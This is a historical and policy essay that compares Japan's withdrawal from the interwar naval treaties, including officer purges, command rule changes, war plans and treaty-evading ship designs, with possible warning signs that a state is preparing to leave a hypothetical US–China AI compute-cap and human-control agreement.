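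The cabinet accepted the London compromise on 1 April 1930. The next day Kato Hiroharu, the chief of the Naval General Staff, told the Emperor that he disagreed. *「大角人事」再考* (Ota 2010), a study of the officers whom Osumi retired, quotes a record of the audience. Kato argued that accepting the American terms would mean changing the defence policy and the fleet requirement that the Emperor had approved in 1923. He did not claim that the terms would make it impossible to defend Japan, so his objection was narrower than the outcry that followed. The quarrel was therefore about whether a cabinet could, despite the General Staff's objection, sign a treaty that ruled out an approved military plan.

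Admiral Kobayashi Seizo, who supported limitation, thought a defence plan should change with circumstances. Without a treaty, he wrote, Japan would have had to pay for a huge building programme in a depression, and the result would have looked like armour on a skeleton. Some officers had wanted to settle the question of authority much earlier. As chief delegate in Washington, Kato Tomosaburo had urged colleagues to consider abolishing the General Staff and to prepare for civilian navy ministers, roughly on the British model.

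Prime Minister Hamaguchi pushed the treaty through the Privy Council in 1930. On 11 June that year, Taniguchi Naomi, an admiral who supported the treaty, replaced Kato as chief of the General Staff. But Kato became a military councillor, one of the senior officers who advised the Emperor, so he stayed on the active list and kept much of his influence.

Foreigners could see some of this. Time reported in 1930 that Kato had refused to attend a farewell dinner for the departing American ambassador. When Takarabe, the navy minister, came back from London and made a courtesy call on him, Kato met him for only the five minutes that etiquette required.

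Hamaguchi had won the dispute over one treaty but had not changed the rules, so the next chief of staff who opposed a limit could make the same complaint.

### The new rules of 1933

In February 1932 Prince Fushimi Hiroyasu, a member of the imperial family, became chief of the General Staff, and Takahashi Sankichi, an ally of Kato, became his deputy. Takahashi revived a plan he had drawn up for Kato ten years earlier, which would move powers from the Navy Ministry to the General Staff.

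The Ministry's Military Affairs Bureau had to draft the new rules, but its head, Terashima Ken, and one of his section chiefs, Inoue Shigeyoshi, opposed them to the end. When the drafting dragged on, Fushimi suggested replacing Inoue. On 13 September 1933 Kato reopened the quarrel of 1930 by sending Takahashi his own account of it for Fushimi to read. The trial of Inukai's killers was nearing its end, and Ota thinks Kato partly meant to help the defendants. Fushimi told him not to meddle. Two days later, when the new rules were nearly settled, Osumi moved Terashima out of the bureau.

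The rules took effect on 1 October 1933, 454 days before Japan gave notice.

| Decision | Before October 1933 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing the size of the fleet | The Navy Ministry led in practice | The General Staff led and consulted the minister |
| Sending orders to ships in peacetime | The navy minister | The chief of the General Staff |
| Appointing and retiring officers | The navy minister | The navy minister on paper, with growing influence from the General Staff |

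A minister who wanted Japan to accept another ratio in 1934 would have had to start from a fleet plan written by the General Staff. I think the new rules were a stronger warning than any single retirement, because they made Hamaguchi's victory much harder to repeat, whoever was minister.

The rules could have had other purposes, however. The army's General Staff already had similar powers, so an observer could have taken the change for routine reorganization. Takahashi said after the war that he had wanted to be ready to fight the United States because he feared that the 1932 fighting in Shanghai could grow into a larger war. An attaché who read the rules as preparation for war would have been partly right, but preparing for war did not necessarily mean leaving the treaties.

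The General Staff's influence also grew beyond what the rules allowed. In May 1934 the vice minister, Hasegawa Kiyoshi, complained that the head of the personnel bureau was taking personnel appointments to Fushimi, and that staff officers were discussing changes he had not heard about. Fushimi was hard to refuse because he was an imperial prince. Osumi's senior adjutant, Iwamura Seiichi, blamed the navy's troubles mainly on the minister, who he said had a disease of saying yes.

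### The officers Osumi retired

The dates in the table come from Ota and from Watanabe (2019), whose *昭和初年における海軍条約派の退潮* reconstructs the fall of Hori Teikichi. The two sources differ slightly on when Terashima retired; Ota gives April 1934. The last column gives the number of days from each retirement to the notice of 29 December 1934.

| Officer | Link with the London treaty | Last regular post | Left the active list | Lead time |
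|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiral Yamanashi Katsunoshin | Vice minister during the talks | Military councillor, until he retired | 11 March 1933 | 658 days |
| Admiral Taniguchi Naomi | Replaced Kato as chief of the General Staff | Military councillor, until he retired | 1 September 1933 | 484 days |
| Vice Admiral Terashima Ken | None direct; he opposed the 1933 rules | Training squadron, until 3 October 1933 | 31 March 1934 | 273 days |
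| Vice Admiral Sakonji Seizo | Senior naval aide to the delegation in London | Sasebo naval station, until 15 November 1933 | 31 March 1934 | 273 days |
| Vice Admiral Hori Teikichi | Head of the Military Affairs Bureau during the talks | First Squadron, until November 1933 | 15 December 1934 | 14 days |
| Vice Admiral Sakano Tsuneyoshi | None direct; he was naval attaché in Washington | Navy publicity committee, until June 1934 | 15 December 1934 | 14 days |

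Four of the six had helped to negotiate the treaty or to get the navy to accept it. Sakonji, for example, had won over members of the delegation's staff who opposed signing. Terashima lost his command after 18 days, and the navy gave illness as the reason. Sakano had told journalists that the navy stayed out of politics and was not campaigning against General Ugaki, a possible prime minister whom hard-liners disliked. Osumi dismissed Sakano against the advice of the vice minister and three other senior officials.

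The retirements had a large effect because the navy chose its ministers from a small group. Eight men held the post between 1912 and 1936. Ota found that, before taking office, they had spent an average of almost six and a half years in the Navy Ministry and just over two in the General Staff. Six of them had been vice minister. Yamanashi, Sakonji and Hori had the usual background for a minister, but the men who became minister after Osumi had mostly held senior posts in the General Staff.

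Ota argues that the retirements left the Ministry unable to answer the General Staff's case for leaving the treaties. Iwamura made a similar point in his diary in 1934, writing that the navy had driven out its ablest men, had nobody left who could look ahead, and was handling the Foreign Ministry badly as a result.

### Hori's last year

Hori was probably the treaty faction's best hope for a future minister, but his retirement came too late to be much use as a warning. A promotion board decided it on 26 October 1934, and Osumi told him four days later, 60 days before Japan gave notice. Yamamoto had already announced in London that Japan wanted to replace the ratios.

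The complaint against Hori was about Shanghai, where he had commanded a squadron in 1932. Officers close to the fleet faction accused him of cowardice because he had been cautious about attacking the Chinese forts at Wusong. Watanabe argues that Hori's critics chose Shanghai because they would have lost an argument about the London treaty. The treaty's supporters had followed procedure carefully, while its opponents had accepted decisions and then gone back on them. Some opponents later tried to have the records destroyed, but a friend of Hori's secretly took a set and gave it to him.

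Osumi seems to have tried to protect Hori, who had once been his chief of staff. In November 1933 he promoted Hori to vice admiral and attached him to the General Staff without regular duties. Sakonji and Terashima left the active list within six months of similar orders, but Hori stayed on it for 13 months. Osumi had spent four months in the same position in the 1920s and then become vice minister, so an outsider could not tell whether Hori's career was ending or about to improve. When Osumi told Hori he was being removed, at an official duck hunt, he apologised for failing to support him and got very drunk.

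The earlier retirements made Hori's easier. Sakonji sat on the board that spared Hori in 1933. By October 1934, Sakonji had retired, two other moderate admirals had moved to posts off the board, and the board had almost no clear supporters of the treaty left. The six retirements were therefore not independent warnings.

Hori's friend Yamamoto had petitioned Fushimi to keep him. On 9 December, while in London arguing for Japan's new demand, Yamamoto wrote to Hori that the navy's future was chilling and that he doubted anyone could save it. He was dismayed by what was happening to the treaty's supporters at home, but foreign delegates could not read his letter.

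### Ordinary retirements and personal rivalry

The navy retired admirals every year, so some of these departures could have been routine. The board that ended Hori's career retired 28 admirals. Nine were vice admirals of the line, meaning sea officers rather than engineers, doctors or ship designers. Watanabe identifies three of the nine as allies of the fleet faction, and only two, Hori and Sakano, are among Osumi's six. Anyone who only counted names would have concluded that the fleet faction was doing slightly worse than its rivals.

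One of those three, Edahara Yurikazu, had graduated first in his naval academy class, as Hori had in the class below. Watanabe knows of no other round of retirements in which the navy removed two top graduates in their early fifties. He sees the retirements partly as a trade in which each faction gave up its star officer.

The officers' ages are better evidence of a purge. Yamanashi left active service at 55, after only a year as a full admiral, and Hori left at 51. The top graduates of the classes just before and after Edahara's and Hori's became full admirals, and one served until 60 and the other until 56.

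Budget cuts explain little, because the navy's budget was growing in 1933 and 1934.

Personal rivalry explains more, at least for Hori. During the fighting at Shanghai, Suetsugu Nobumasa repeatedly offered him reinforcements. Hori refused them because he thought they would get in the way, and by his own account Suetsugu resented it bitterly. Their relations were already poor because Hori worked closely with Yamanashi, Suetsugu's opponent in 1930. Rumours that Hori was plotting against Suetsugu then turned Kato against Hori. Feuds like this can occur in a navy that is content with its treaties, but these enemies were also on opposite sides of the argument over ratios.

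Hard-liners lost ground too. In June 1934 someone leaked details of a confidential meeting of military councillors, at which Kato and Suetsugu had taken a hard line on naval limits and Kobayashi and Nomura a moderate one. Later that month Suetsugu forwarded a joint petition from ships' captains who shared his views. Fushimi lost confidence in both Kato and Suetsugu. That November Suetsugu, the commander of the Combined Fleet (Japan's main fighting force), moved to a shore command. The move might have reassured a foreign attaché, but the choice of Takahashi as the fleet's new commander would not have.

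### What outsiders could see

The names, posts and dates were public, but the real reasons were not, and the stated reasons could be false. Newspaper reports were no more reliable. On 18 September 1933 the *Tokyo Nichinichi* reported that Kato intended to retire. Kato thought Terashima had planted the story, and the rumour was one reason Terashima lost his command.

The best evidence for why Osumi retired these men comes from diaries and memoirs that no embassy could read. In *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, Asada (1993) used naval records that historians had not used before to trace what he calls hidden moves and countermoves within the navy. But even without inside information, a foreign attaché could have compared the published retirements with a list of the officers who had worked on the treaty, and would have seen a pattern by the end of 1933.

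### Removals in Beijing and Washington

China has removed far more senior officers than Osumi did. In July 2023 the government replaced the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based nuclear missiles, and that October Li Shangfu lost his post as defence minister. In October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the Communist Party had expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In January 2026 the ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its joint staff.

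The authorities usually gave corruption as the reason, and the army's newspaper also accused Zhang and Liu of undermining Xi's control of the armed forces. Neither motive has an obvious connection with AI. A monitor who treated each removal as a warning would also have raised a series of false alarms, because the two governments were still making new commitments. Biden and Xi agreed on their statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024, in the middle of the purge, and Washington and Beijing agreed on the incident channel eight months after the investigation of Zhang began.

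A removal would be a stronger warning sign if the person removed had a known role in an agreement, such as the general responsible for keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions or the engineer who receives foreign inspectors at a data centre. The official reason would matter less, because a corruption charge can be true and still be a pretext. China publishes little about who holds such jobs, so outsiders will often be unable to judge how much a removal matters.

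American turnover is easier to follow, and much of it depends on elections. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council staff and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side at the Geneva talks in May 2024. Chhabra left with the Biden administration in January 2025, and his successor, David Feith, lost the job that April. The channel lapsed with this turnover, and the election had given only 76 days' warning before the inauguration.

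The agencies in charge have also changed. In 2024 they were the National Security Council, the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, and now they are the Treasury and the two countries' trade officials. In Japan in 1933, by contrast, authority went to the officers whose war plans the ratios restricted. A closer match would be giving the American defence department or China's Central Military Commission the final say over a compute cap, especially if its leaders wanted models larger than the cap allowed.

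### Counting who is still in post

A monitor could measure turnover by the share of an agreement's negotiators and technical staff who are still in their jobs. It should list these people on the day of signing, before anyone knows who will leave. For the hypothetical cap of 10²⁷ operations, the list would include the negotiators, the officials who compile the data-centre declarations, the inspectors, and the engineers who repeat stretches of training to check a developer's account. Every three months the monitor would record whether each person had stayed in the same job, been promoted, moved elsewhere or left, and whether anyone had filled the vacancy.

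Suppose the list has 20 names and a quarter of such officials normally leave in a year. About 15 should remain after 12 months. If people leave independently of each other, the chance that 10 or fewer remain is about 1.4 per cent, so a loss of that size would need explaining. But political appointees leave together after an election. The monitor should count career staff separately and compare their departure rate with that of colleagues in the same agency who work on something else.

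The measure would have given a fairly early warning in Japan. Ota links four of the retired officers directly to the London treaty: Yamanashi, Taniguchi, Sakonji and Hori. All four were on the active list in January 1933, but by the end of that November, 13 months before Japan gave notice, none of them held a regular post. This result makes the measure look better than it should, because the four names come from a list of men whom Osumi retired. A list drawn up in 1930 would also have included treaty supporters who did well, such as Okada, who became prime minister, and Kobayashi, who stayed on the active list until 1936.

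A government could also leave officials in their posts but take away their authority, as the new rules did to Navy Ministry officials. The monitor would need to record who signs the declarations, who can refuse an inspection and who must approve a notice of termination. These facts change rarely, so any change would be easy to notice.

In China the main difficulty would be getting the officials' names. The agreement could help by requiring each government to list the officials responsible for declarations and inspections, and to report any replacement within 30 days. The incident channel needs a similar list anyway, because each government has to assign someone to answer it.

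## War plans and weapons design, in navies and in AI

By October 1933, when the Naval General Staff won the power to propose the size of the fleet, it had been preparing for the same war for about 25 years. Its officers expected an American fleet to cross the Pacific, and they planned to wear it down on the way and then destroy it in one decisive battle near Japan. Their demand for a fleet 70 per cent the size of America's came from this plan. A foreigner who understood the plan could have seen why they resented a limit of 60 per cent, but would have struggled to predict from it whether Japan would leave the treaties, let alone when.

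### Attrition and the decisive battle

By 1904, Akiyama Saneyuki, an instructor at the Naval Staff College in Tokyo, had worked out the basic idea of weakening an enemy fleet with successive attacks as it approached Japan, before the main fleets met. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Akiyama Saneyuki and Japanese Naval Doctrine* describes how he drafted the battle orders for Togo's victory over the Russian fleet at Tsushima in 1905. His seven-stage plan, which combined a daylight battle with night torpedo attacks, became the navy's model.

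The navy then applied the model to the United States. Japan's national defence policy of 1907 named the Americans as the navy's "hypothetical enemy". Asada, in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), thinks this was at first little more than a convenient argument for a bigger budget. Under the more definite strategy attached to the 1918 version, Japan would capture the American base on Luzon, in the Philippines, then intercept the approaching American fleet in the western Pacific and annihilate it.

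In 1923 the planners added large, fast submarines to attack the Americans repeatedly during the crossing. Suetsugu, later a leader of the fleet faction, worked out the method while commanding a submarine squadron. By 1929 the staff also wanted heavy cruisers to help wear down the American fleet. In the final version, according to NavWeaps, submarines and surface raiders would strike first; fast battleships, cruisers and destroyers would attack at night; and the battle line would engage at dawn.

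All this assumed that the Americans would come quickly. Most staff officers thought the loss of the Philippines would anger the American public so much that the fleet would have to sail at once. Others worried that the United States might wait until it had overwhelming strength, which would waste Japan's efforts to keep up the ratio. They were right to worry, because from 1934 the American navy planned to advance in steps, building bases along the way, as Zimm notes in *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2*.

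### Why 70 per cent seemed enough

Japanese planners assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be at least 50 per cent larger than the defending one. If Japan had 70 per cent of the American tonnage, the American fleet would be 43 per cent larger than Japan's (10 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.43), slightly less than an attacker needed. If Japan had 60 per cent, the American fleet would be 67 per cent larger, which was more than enough. Officers therefore treated the ten percentage points as the difference between victory and defeat.

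The Americans reached a similar answer from their own rule of thumb, that a fleet lost 10 per cent of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles it sailed from its main base. Wear, fouled hulls, low morale and enemy attacks contributed to the loss. By this rule, an American fleet of 10 fighting 3,000 miles from its base would have the strength of 7. It would match a Japanese fleet of 7 but be a sixth stronger than a fleet of 6.

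These comparisons understate how much a small advantage matters in a gun battle. The larger fleet fires more shots, and each of its ships receives a smaller share of the enemy's. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, put this into equations during the First World War. Let A and B be the numbers of ships on each side, and a and b the rates at which one ship on each side destroys enemy ships. Side A then loses ships at the rate bB and side B at the rate aA, so aA² − bB² stays constant. A fleet's fighting power is therefore the quality of its ships multiplied by the square of their number.

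If the ships are equally good, each fleet's strength is the square of its number of ships, so 10 against 7 becomes 100 against 49. The number of ships the winner has left is the square root of the difference, so the Americans would sink all seven Japanese ships and have about seven of their own left. Under this rule, Japan would also lose with 70 per cent of the American fleet, unless the Americans lost strength before the main battle.

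| American strength on arrival | Result against 7 Japanese ships | Result against 6 Japanese ships |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no losses on the way) | Americans win with 7.1 left | Americans win with 8.0 left |
| 8 | Americans win with 3.9 left | Americans win with 5.3 left |
| 7 | Even | Americans win with 3.6 left |
| 6 | Japanese win with 3.6 left | Even |

To make the battle even, Japan needed to remove 30 per cent of the American strength if its fleet was 70 per cent as strong, and 40 per cent if its fleet was 60 per cent as strong.

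The square law also fits the older Japanese hope of meeting the American Pacific and Atlantic fleets separately. If each American fleet had five ships, seven Japanese ships would have a fighting power of 49, against 25 for each American fleet. Japan would win the first battle with 4.9 ships left, then narrowly lose the second, with one American ship surviving. Six Japanese ships would have a power of only 36, and the second American fleet would finish with 3.7 ships. Japan would break even at 70.7 per cent of the combined American strength. The match with the Japanese navy's own figure of 70 per cent may be a coincidence, since the navy had settled on it by 1907, about a decade before Lanchester published his equations.

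The law depends on several assumptions:

- Every ship can fire at any enemy ship throughout the battle.
- Crews shift to a new target as soon as the old one sinks.
- The rate of hits per gun stays constant.
- Ships on the same side are equally good.
- Neither side retreats or receives reinforcements.

Most of these assumptions did not hold in real battles. Ships at opposite ends of two long battle lines might be out of range of each other, and darkness and smoke reduced hits unevenly.

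Tonnage was also a poor measure of a ship's fighting strength. In the 1920s the American Naval War College scored ships by their firepower and by how many hits they could absorb. Britain's fleet had the same tonnage allowance as America's but better guns for long-range fire, and the college calculated that the British fleet was three to six times as strong as the American one at 24,000 to 30,000 yards. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* counts 180 heavy guns in the American battle fleet under the 1922 treaty and 96 in the Japanese one, or 53 per cent of the American total.

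Japanese officers did not all treat 70 per cent as a fixed requirement. At the Geneva naval conference of 1927, which failed, Japan's chief naval adviser, Kobayashi Seizo, reported that a compromise at 65 per cent for cruisers and destroyers would not harm the country's defence. Vice Minister Osumi, who later became navy minister, rebuked him. By the late 1920s Kato Hiroharu had come to think even 70 per cent insufficient, because the new 10,000-ton cruisers could cross the Pacific so easily.

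### Making up for numbers, 1930–1934

Under the square law, with six ships against ten, each Japanese ship needed to be 2.8 times as effective as an American one to make the battle even. If the Americans had already lost 30 per cent of their ships during the crossing, the figure fell to 1.4. The Japanese navy therefore worked on training, better ships and attrition at the same time. Four cruisers collided during a night exercise in August 1927, causing 120 casualties, and Kato then told his commanders to drill even harder.

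Longer range was a promising way to gain an advantage. In a NavWeaps simulation of a battle between two fleets of four identical battleships, one side could open fire ten minutes before the other could reply. The side that fired first sank all four opponents and lost one and a half ships' worth of strength. Building fewer but better ships worked badly. In another simulation, two ships with 50 per cent more destructive guns and 50 per cent more endurance lost to four ordinary ships, which finished with nearly three ships' worth of strength.

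Much of the improvement was legal, because the Washington treaty let each navy add up to 3,000 tons to an old battleship for protection against aircraft and submarines, and delegates in London informally agreed to allow more. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* reports that Japan began rebuilding the battleships *Fuso* and *Yamashiro* in 1930, finished in 1935, and then went on to the rest of the battle fleet. The aim was to defeat the American navy in the decisive battle, but an attaché could not have treated the work as a sign that Japan would leave the treaties, because the United States had modernised its own battleships under the Washington treaty, after the War College's figures helped to persuade Congress to pay for longer-range gunfire.

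The navy also moved effort into weapons that the treaties did not limit. It developed the Type 93 torpedo, which ran on oxygen and could travel more than 20 kilometres at high speed, much farther than American torpedoes. It also worked on long-range land-based bombers, since the treaties capped aircraft carriers but not aircraft. The political scientist Hedley Bull, whom the historian Ernest May cites in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, argued that the limits on big-gun ships had encouraged work on carriers and submarines in general. This suggests that such a shift is a normal response to a treaty rather than a special sign of Japanese bad faith.

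Some ships came closer to the limits of what the treaties allowed. The London treaty exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons, so Japan built torpedo boats just below that size and gave them the weapons of much larger ships. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934. The treaty also did not count support ships in its tonnage totals. In 1933 Japan laid down the submarine tender *Taigei* with a hull that could be converted into an aircraft carrier, and it made the conversion during the war.

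The *Mogami* class cruisers, begun in 1931, were designed for a similar change. They carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, which made them light cruisers under the London treaty. The navy could exchange the gun mountings for ones with 8-inch guns, and did so after the treaties lapsed. Japan declared the ships at 8,500 tons, but when American designers put fifteen 6-inch guns on a cruiser, it came to almost 10,000 tons. A foreign naval architect could reasonably have doubted the Japanese figure.

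Other ships were heavier than declared too. Zimm puts the *Nachi* class of heavy cruisers at least 1,000 tons over the 10,000-ton limit, and more likely 3,000. He lists the carriers *Soryu* and *Hiryu* at a declared 10,500 tons and an actual weight of over 18,000. The treaties weighed ships without fuel, so part of the gap may come from a different way of measuring. Zimm suggests that overweight designs probably made it necessary to end the treaty. That is doubtful, at least for the cruisers, because a navy that can hide the excess weight does not have to leave, and Japan stayed in the treaties for years after completing the *Nachi* class by 1929.

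Histories of the battleship *Yamato* usually date the Naval General Staff's first request for a study of a battleship with 18.1-inch guns to October 1934. Zimm places the start of design work immediately after Japan announced that it would leave the treaties. The Washington treaty allowed no gun above 16 inches and no battleship above 35,000 tons, so understating the ship's weight could not have made it compliant. The *Yamato* eventually displaced over 60,000 tons. Japan laid her down in November 1937, less than a year after the treaties lapsed.

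| Development | Date | What outsiders could know by December 1934 | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships rebuilt for longer service | From 1930 | Public | Over 4 years |
| *Mogami* cruisers, declared at 8,500 tons | Begun October 1931 | Guns and declared weight public; excess weight open to inference | About 3 years |
| Submarine tender *Taigei* | Laid down 1933 | Ship public; later conversion open to inference | Over a year |
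| *Tomozuru* capsizes | 12 March 1934 | Accident public; overloading open to inference | 292 days |
| Submarine campaign against an American crossing | From 1923 | Plan secret; the demand for 78,000 tons of submarines public | About 5 years for the demand |
| Type 93 torpedo | Early 1930s | Secret | None |
| Request for a battleship with 18.1-inch guns | October 1934 | Secret | None |

The secrecy lasted into the war. In 1942 American naval intelligence still listed the *Yamato* at 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns. The Japanese navy's Fighting Instructions, which grew out of Akiyama's teaching, were top secret, and a 1944 scholarly article claimed that the Japanese had published no significant work of their own on sea power.

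However, the outline of the plan was not secret. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that American and Japanese war plans assumed the same Pacific battle. Ordinary readers could also learn about the rivalry from *Sea Power in the Pacific*, a study of the two navies. Its preface thanks both the American Navy Department and Japan's naval attaché in London for their help.

### Could anyone have used the plan as a warning?

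Doctrine's main weakness as a warning sign is that it stayed the same while policy changed. According to Bailey, Japan based its naval strategy on interception and attrition from 1907 to 1940, and the ratios it thought necessary barely changed. Japan signed two naval treaties during that time and left both, so the doctrine was present whether Japan was joining or leaving, which gives it a likelihood ratio of one as a sign of withdrawal.

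Japan's secret war plans might have misled a foreign attaché who stole them to learn whether Japan would leave the treaties. The national defence policy of 1923 described a clash with the United States as inevitable "sooner or later", but Japan did not give notice for another eleven years. In 1928 a navy committee under Nomura insisted on 70 per cent of American strength in auxiliary ships, but also found the Washington treaty "on the whole advantageous" to Japan because it limited two much richer industrial powers, even though it held Japan to 60 per cent. Officers with the same war plan could therefore want to stay or to leave, depending on what they expected the Americans to build without a treaty.

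Every navy plans for war with its strongest rival, so nobody should have expected the existence of a plan to serve as a warning. A more useful sign would be a plan that a country cannot carry out while it obeys the treaty. Zimm reports that the Japanese repeatedly tested the attrition plan in war games through the 1920s and early 1930s, and that the light forces never found the American fleet early and precisely enough to concentrate their attacks. On the arithmetic above, a 60 per cent fleet loses without attrition. The failures in the games were therefore a strong reason to want more ships, but foreigners did not see the games.

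A country can stay in a treaty even if its war plan fails. American war games showed that a direct dash to the Philippines could end in disaster, and the navy changed its plan while the United States stayed in the treaty. Japan could also have adapted, for example by relying on the limits on Pacific bases to slow an American advance.

A public version of the test would have given a very early but poor warning. Japan needed the submarines it demanded in 1929 for its attrition plan, but in 1930 it settled for about two-thirds of that tonnage. From then on, anyone who knew what the submarines were for could see that the plan did not fit the treaty, yet Japan did not leave for more than four years.

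The battleship request passes the test much better, because no government could build that ship and still honour the Washington treaty. But it was secret, and it came at most three months before the notice. Design studies also cost little, and American designers drew up "maximum battleships" in 1916 and 1917 that the navy never built. A forbidden design becomes serious evidence when someone pays for the guns or enlarges a dock to fit the hull.

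Japan's doctrine is therefore recognizable as a warning mainly in hindsight. Its ships were more useful to observers at the time, because implausible weights and overloaded small vessels suggested that the navy was straining against the treaty limits. But observers could not tell from the ships whether Japan would leave the treaties, cheat or ask for better terms.

### Military AI doctrine and human control

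Interest in military AI is as common today as interest in battleships was then. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Kitsch Liao told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to decide faster and act before its adversaries. American commanders want the same advantage. None of this conflicts with the understanding that Bessent described in November 2026, under which no major military operation would start without human involvement.

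The written policies are also loose. The Pentagon's 2023 Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review certain kinds before development and again before use. The Pentagon can waive the review in urgent cases. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China defined the autonomous weapons it was concerned about so narrowly that a weapon would qualify only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. A government could build many autonomous weapons without violating either text.

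The test of whether a plan fits the agreement works better for AI than it did for Japan's navy, because human control takes time and a monitor can sometimes calculate how much. If three officers in an exercise must approve 600 machine-selected targets an hour between them, each has 18 seconds per target, with no breaks. If the published plan also expects them to check for civilians, it cannot be carried out as written. Either the officers will approve the machine's selections without checking or the commanders will remove them from the process.

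The table applies the same test to invented examples of plans a government might announce, including some that would conflict with the hypothetical cap of 10²⁷ operations.

| Announced plan | Human involvement in major operations | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| AI will help commanders decide faster | Compatible | Compatible |
| Drones may choose targets after losing contact | Compatible if a person ordered the operation, but not with the broader promise about "any military decisions" | Compatible |
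| Forces will launch a large counterattack on a machine's warning, before a commander sees it | Incompatible | Compatible |
| The armed forces will always have the world's most powerful model | Compatible | Strained, because both countries have the same cap |
| The defence budget will pay for a training run of 10²⁸ operations | Compatible | Incompatible, unless the run starts after the agreement ends |

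The last row is the closest match to the *Yamato*. A government could lawfully plan such a run for the sixth year of a five-year agreement, just as Japan could lawfully design a giant battleship for 1937. A monitor should therefore record a run's planned start date as well as its size. The general hostility to limits that Trump expressed in Shenzhen is weaker evidence, because he was not bound by a cap. A president who had signed one would contradict himself by saying the same things.

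### What outsiders could check

Autonomy is hard to detect by looking at a weapon. An attaché could count a cruiser's guns, but a software update could let a drone choose its own targets without changing its appearance. Published rules are easier to monitor. If the Pentagon dropped its review of autonomous weapons, or began granting waivers routinely, journalists and members of Congress would have a fair chance of finding out. China publishes much less about its command procedures, so evidence from exercises, procurement notices and military journals would matter more there, and finding none would mean little.

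Preparations to break a compute cap would leave more physical traces, and inspectors could look for convertible designs like Japan's. A data centre that supposedly only runs finished models for customers might have network links fast enough to train one model across all its chips. Like the *Taigei*, it would be legal and easy to convert. Some fast links are also useful for running large models, so inspectors would need to ask why the operator had paid for more than that work required.

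Developers could also move work into categories that the cap does not cover. They could train several models just below 10²⁷ operations and combine them, or use far more compute to run a finished model, for example by letting it work longer on each problem. A military laboratory that suddenly moved its budget from training to these methods would be acting as navies did when they turned to submarines and aircraft after 1922. Most developers acting in good faith would probably do the same, so the shift alone would be a poor warning sign. Negotiators could still take it as evidence that the cap was losing its effect.

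Sites just below the 10,000-chip threshold for declaration are a close counterpart to the 600-ton torpedo boats. A monitor could compare the number of sites estimated to have between 9,000 and 10,000 chips with the number between 10,000 and 11,000. If no one were avoiding declaration, the two groups should be roughly equal, and the chance of 16 or more of 20 sites falling in the lower group would be about 0.6 per cent. Some companies would stay below the line merely to avoid paperwork, so the next step would be to find out who owns the sites and whether any share a fast connection or a military customer.

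## Shipbuilding and compute as measures of a buildup

Outsiders in the 1930s could follow shipbuilding more easily than war plans, because legislatures voted the money in public and a cruiser on a slipway was hard to hide. Judging a government's intentions from its shipbuilding was harder, because the treaties allowed nearly all the ships that Japan, the United States and Britain began between 1930 and 1934. A government could build many ships whether it intended to stay in the treaties or leave them.

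### Japan's replenishment programmes

When Hamaguchi's cabinet accepted the London treaty, it promised the navy extra spending to make up for the treaty's supposed defects, "economic and other circumstances permitting". The navy then asked for 500 million yen. According to *Katō's final years*, a book chapter on Kato Hiroharu, the government wanted to cut this by about 125 million yen and the navy refused to go below 378 million. The quarrel became public before they compromised.

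As expected, Kato joined the demand for ships, but so did officers who had supported the treaty. Taniguchi, his successor as chief of the Naval General Staff, was determined to hold the cabinet to its promise. Kobayashi Seizo, by then vice minister, complained in October 1930 that with the sum offered "the Navy can move neither hand nor foot". An attaché who took a demand for ships as hostility to the treaty would have misjudged both men.

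The cabinet approved the first replenishment programme in November 1930 and the Diet passed it in 1931. It provided 247 million yen over six years for 39 ships, and another 45 million for 14 naval air groups. *Imperial Japanese Navy (IJN) Production Plans* lists four *Mogami*-class cruisers, 12 destroyers and nine submarines among the ships. The total of 292 million yen is well below the navy's minimum, perhaps because the navy's demand covered more than ships and aircraft.

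According to Andrade's *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, Japan announced plans in January 1933 for an aircraft carrier, a light cruiser, seven destroyers and six submarines. In July it added another carrier, another cruiser and seven more destroyers. A telegram from Tokyo dated 10 July, printed in the Taranaki Daily News as *Japanese Navy Building* (1933), lists the combined total of two carriers, two cruisers, 14 destroyers and six submarines, so the July plan was probably the January plan with more ships. The telegram also reported that the navy staff meant to build up to the London limits.

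In 1934 the Navy Ministry submitted its second replenishment programme, with the same number of carriers, cruisers and destroyers but only four submarines. It covered 48 ships in all and cost 432 million yen, plus 33 million for eight air groups.

The mix of ships changed more than the number. In the 1931 programme, 14 of the 39 ships (36 per cent) were torpedo boats, minelayers and minesweepers, which the treaty's tonnage totals probably did not count. In the 1934 programme, 26 of the 48 (54 per cent) were uncapped types, namely torpedo boats, submarine chasers, seaplane tenders, oilers and a repair ship. The navy could later convert some of these into carriers. This shift was a better sign of strain than the size of the programme, because a navy with little room left under its limits had to spend new money on other types of ship. However, the navy later cancelled eight of the torpedo boats,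 and a navy content with its treaties might also have needed oilers.

### American building from Hoover to Vinson-Trammell

For nearly three years after the London treaty, the American navy could not get Congress to pay for the fleet that the treaty allowed. In September 1931 President Hoover announced that he would slow the building programme sharply and begin no new ships in 1932–33. In January 1932 Carl Vinson, chairman of the House Naval Affairs Committee, proposed 120 ships at a cost of over $616 million, but the House never debated his bill. In February 1933 the navy secretary warned that a proposed 5 per cent budget cut would leave the active fleet with 66 per cent of Japan's strength. Congress dropped the cut, but a Japanese officer reading the American debate that month would have seen little sign that the United States was about to build more warships.

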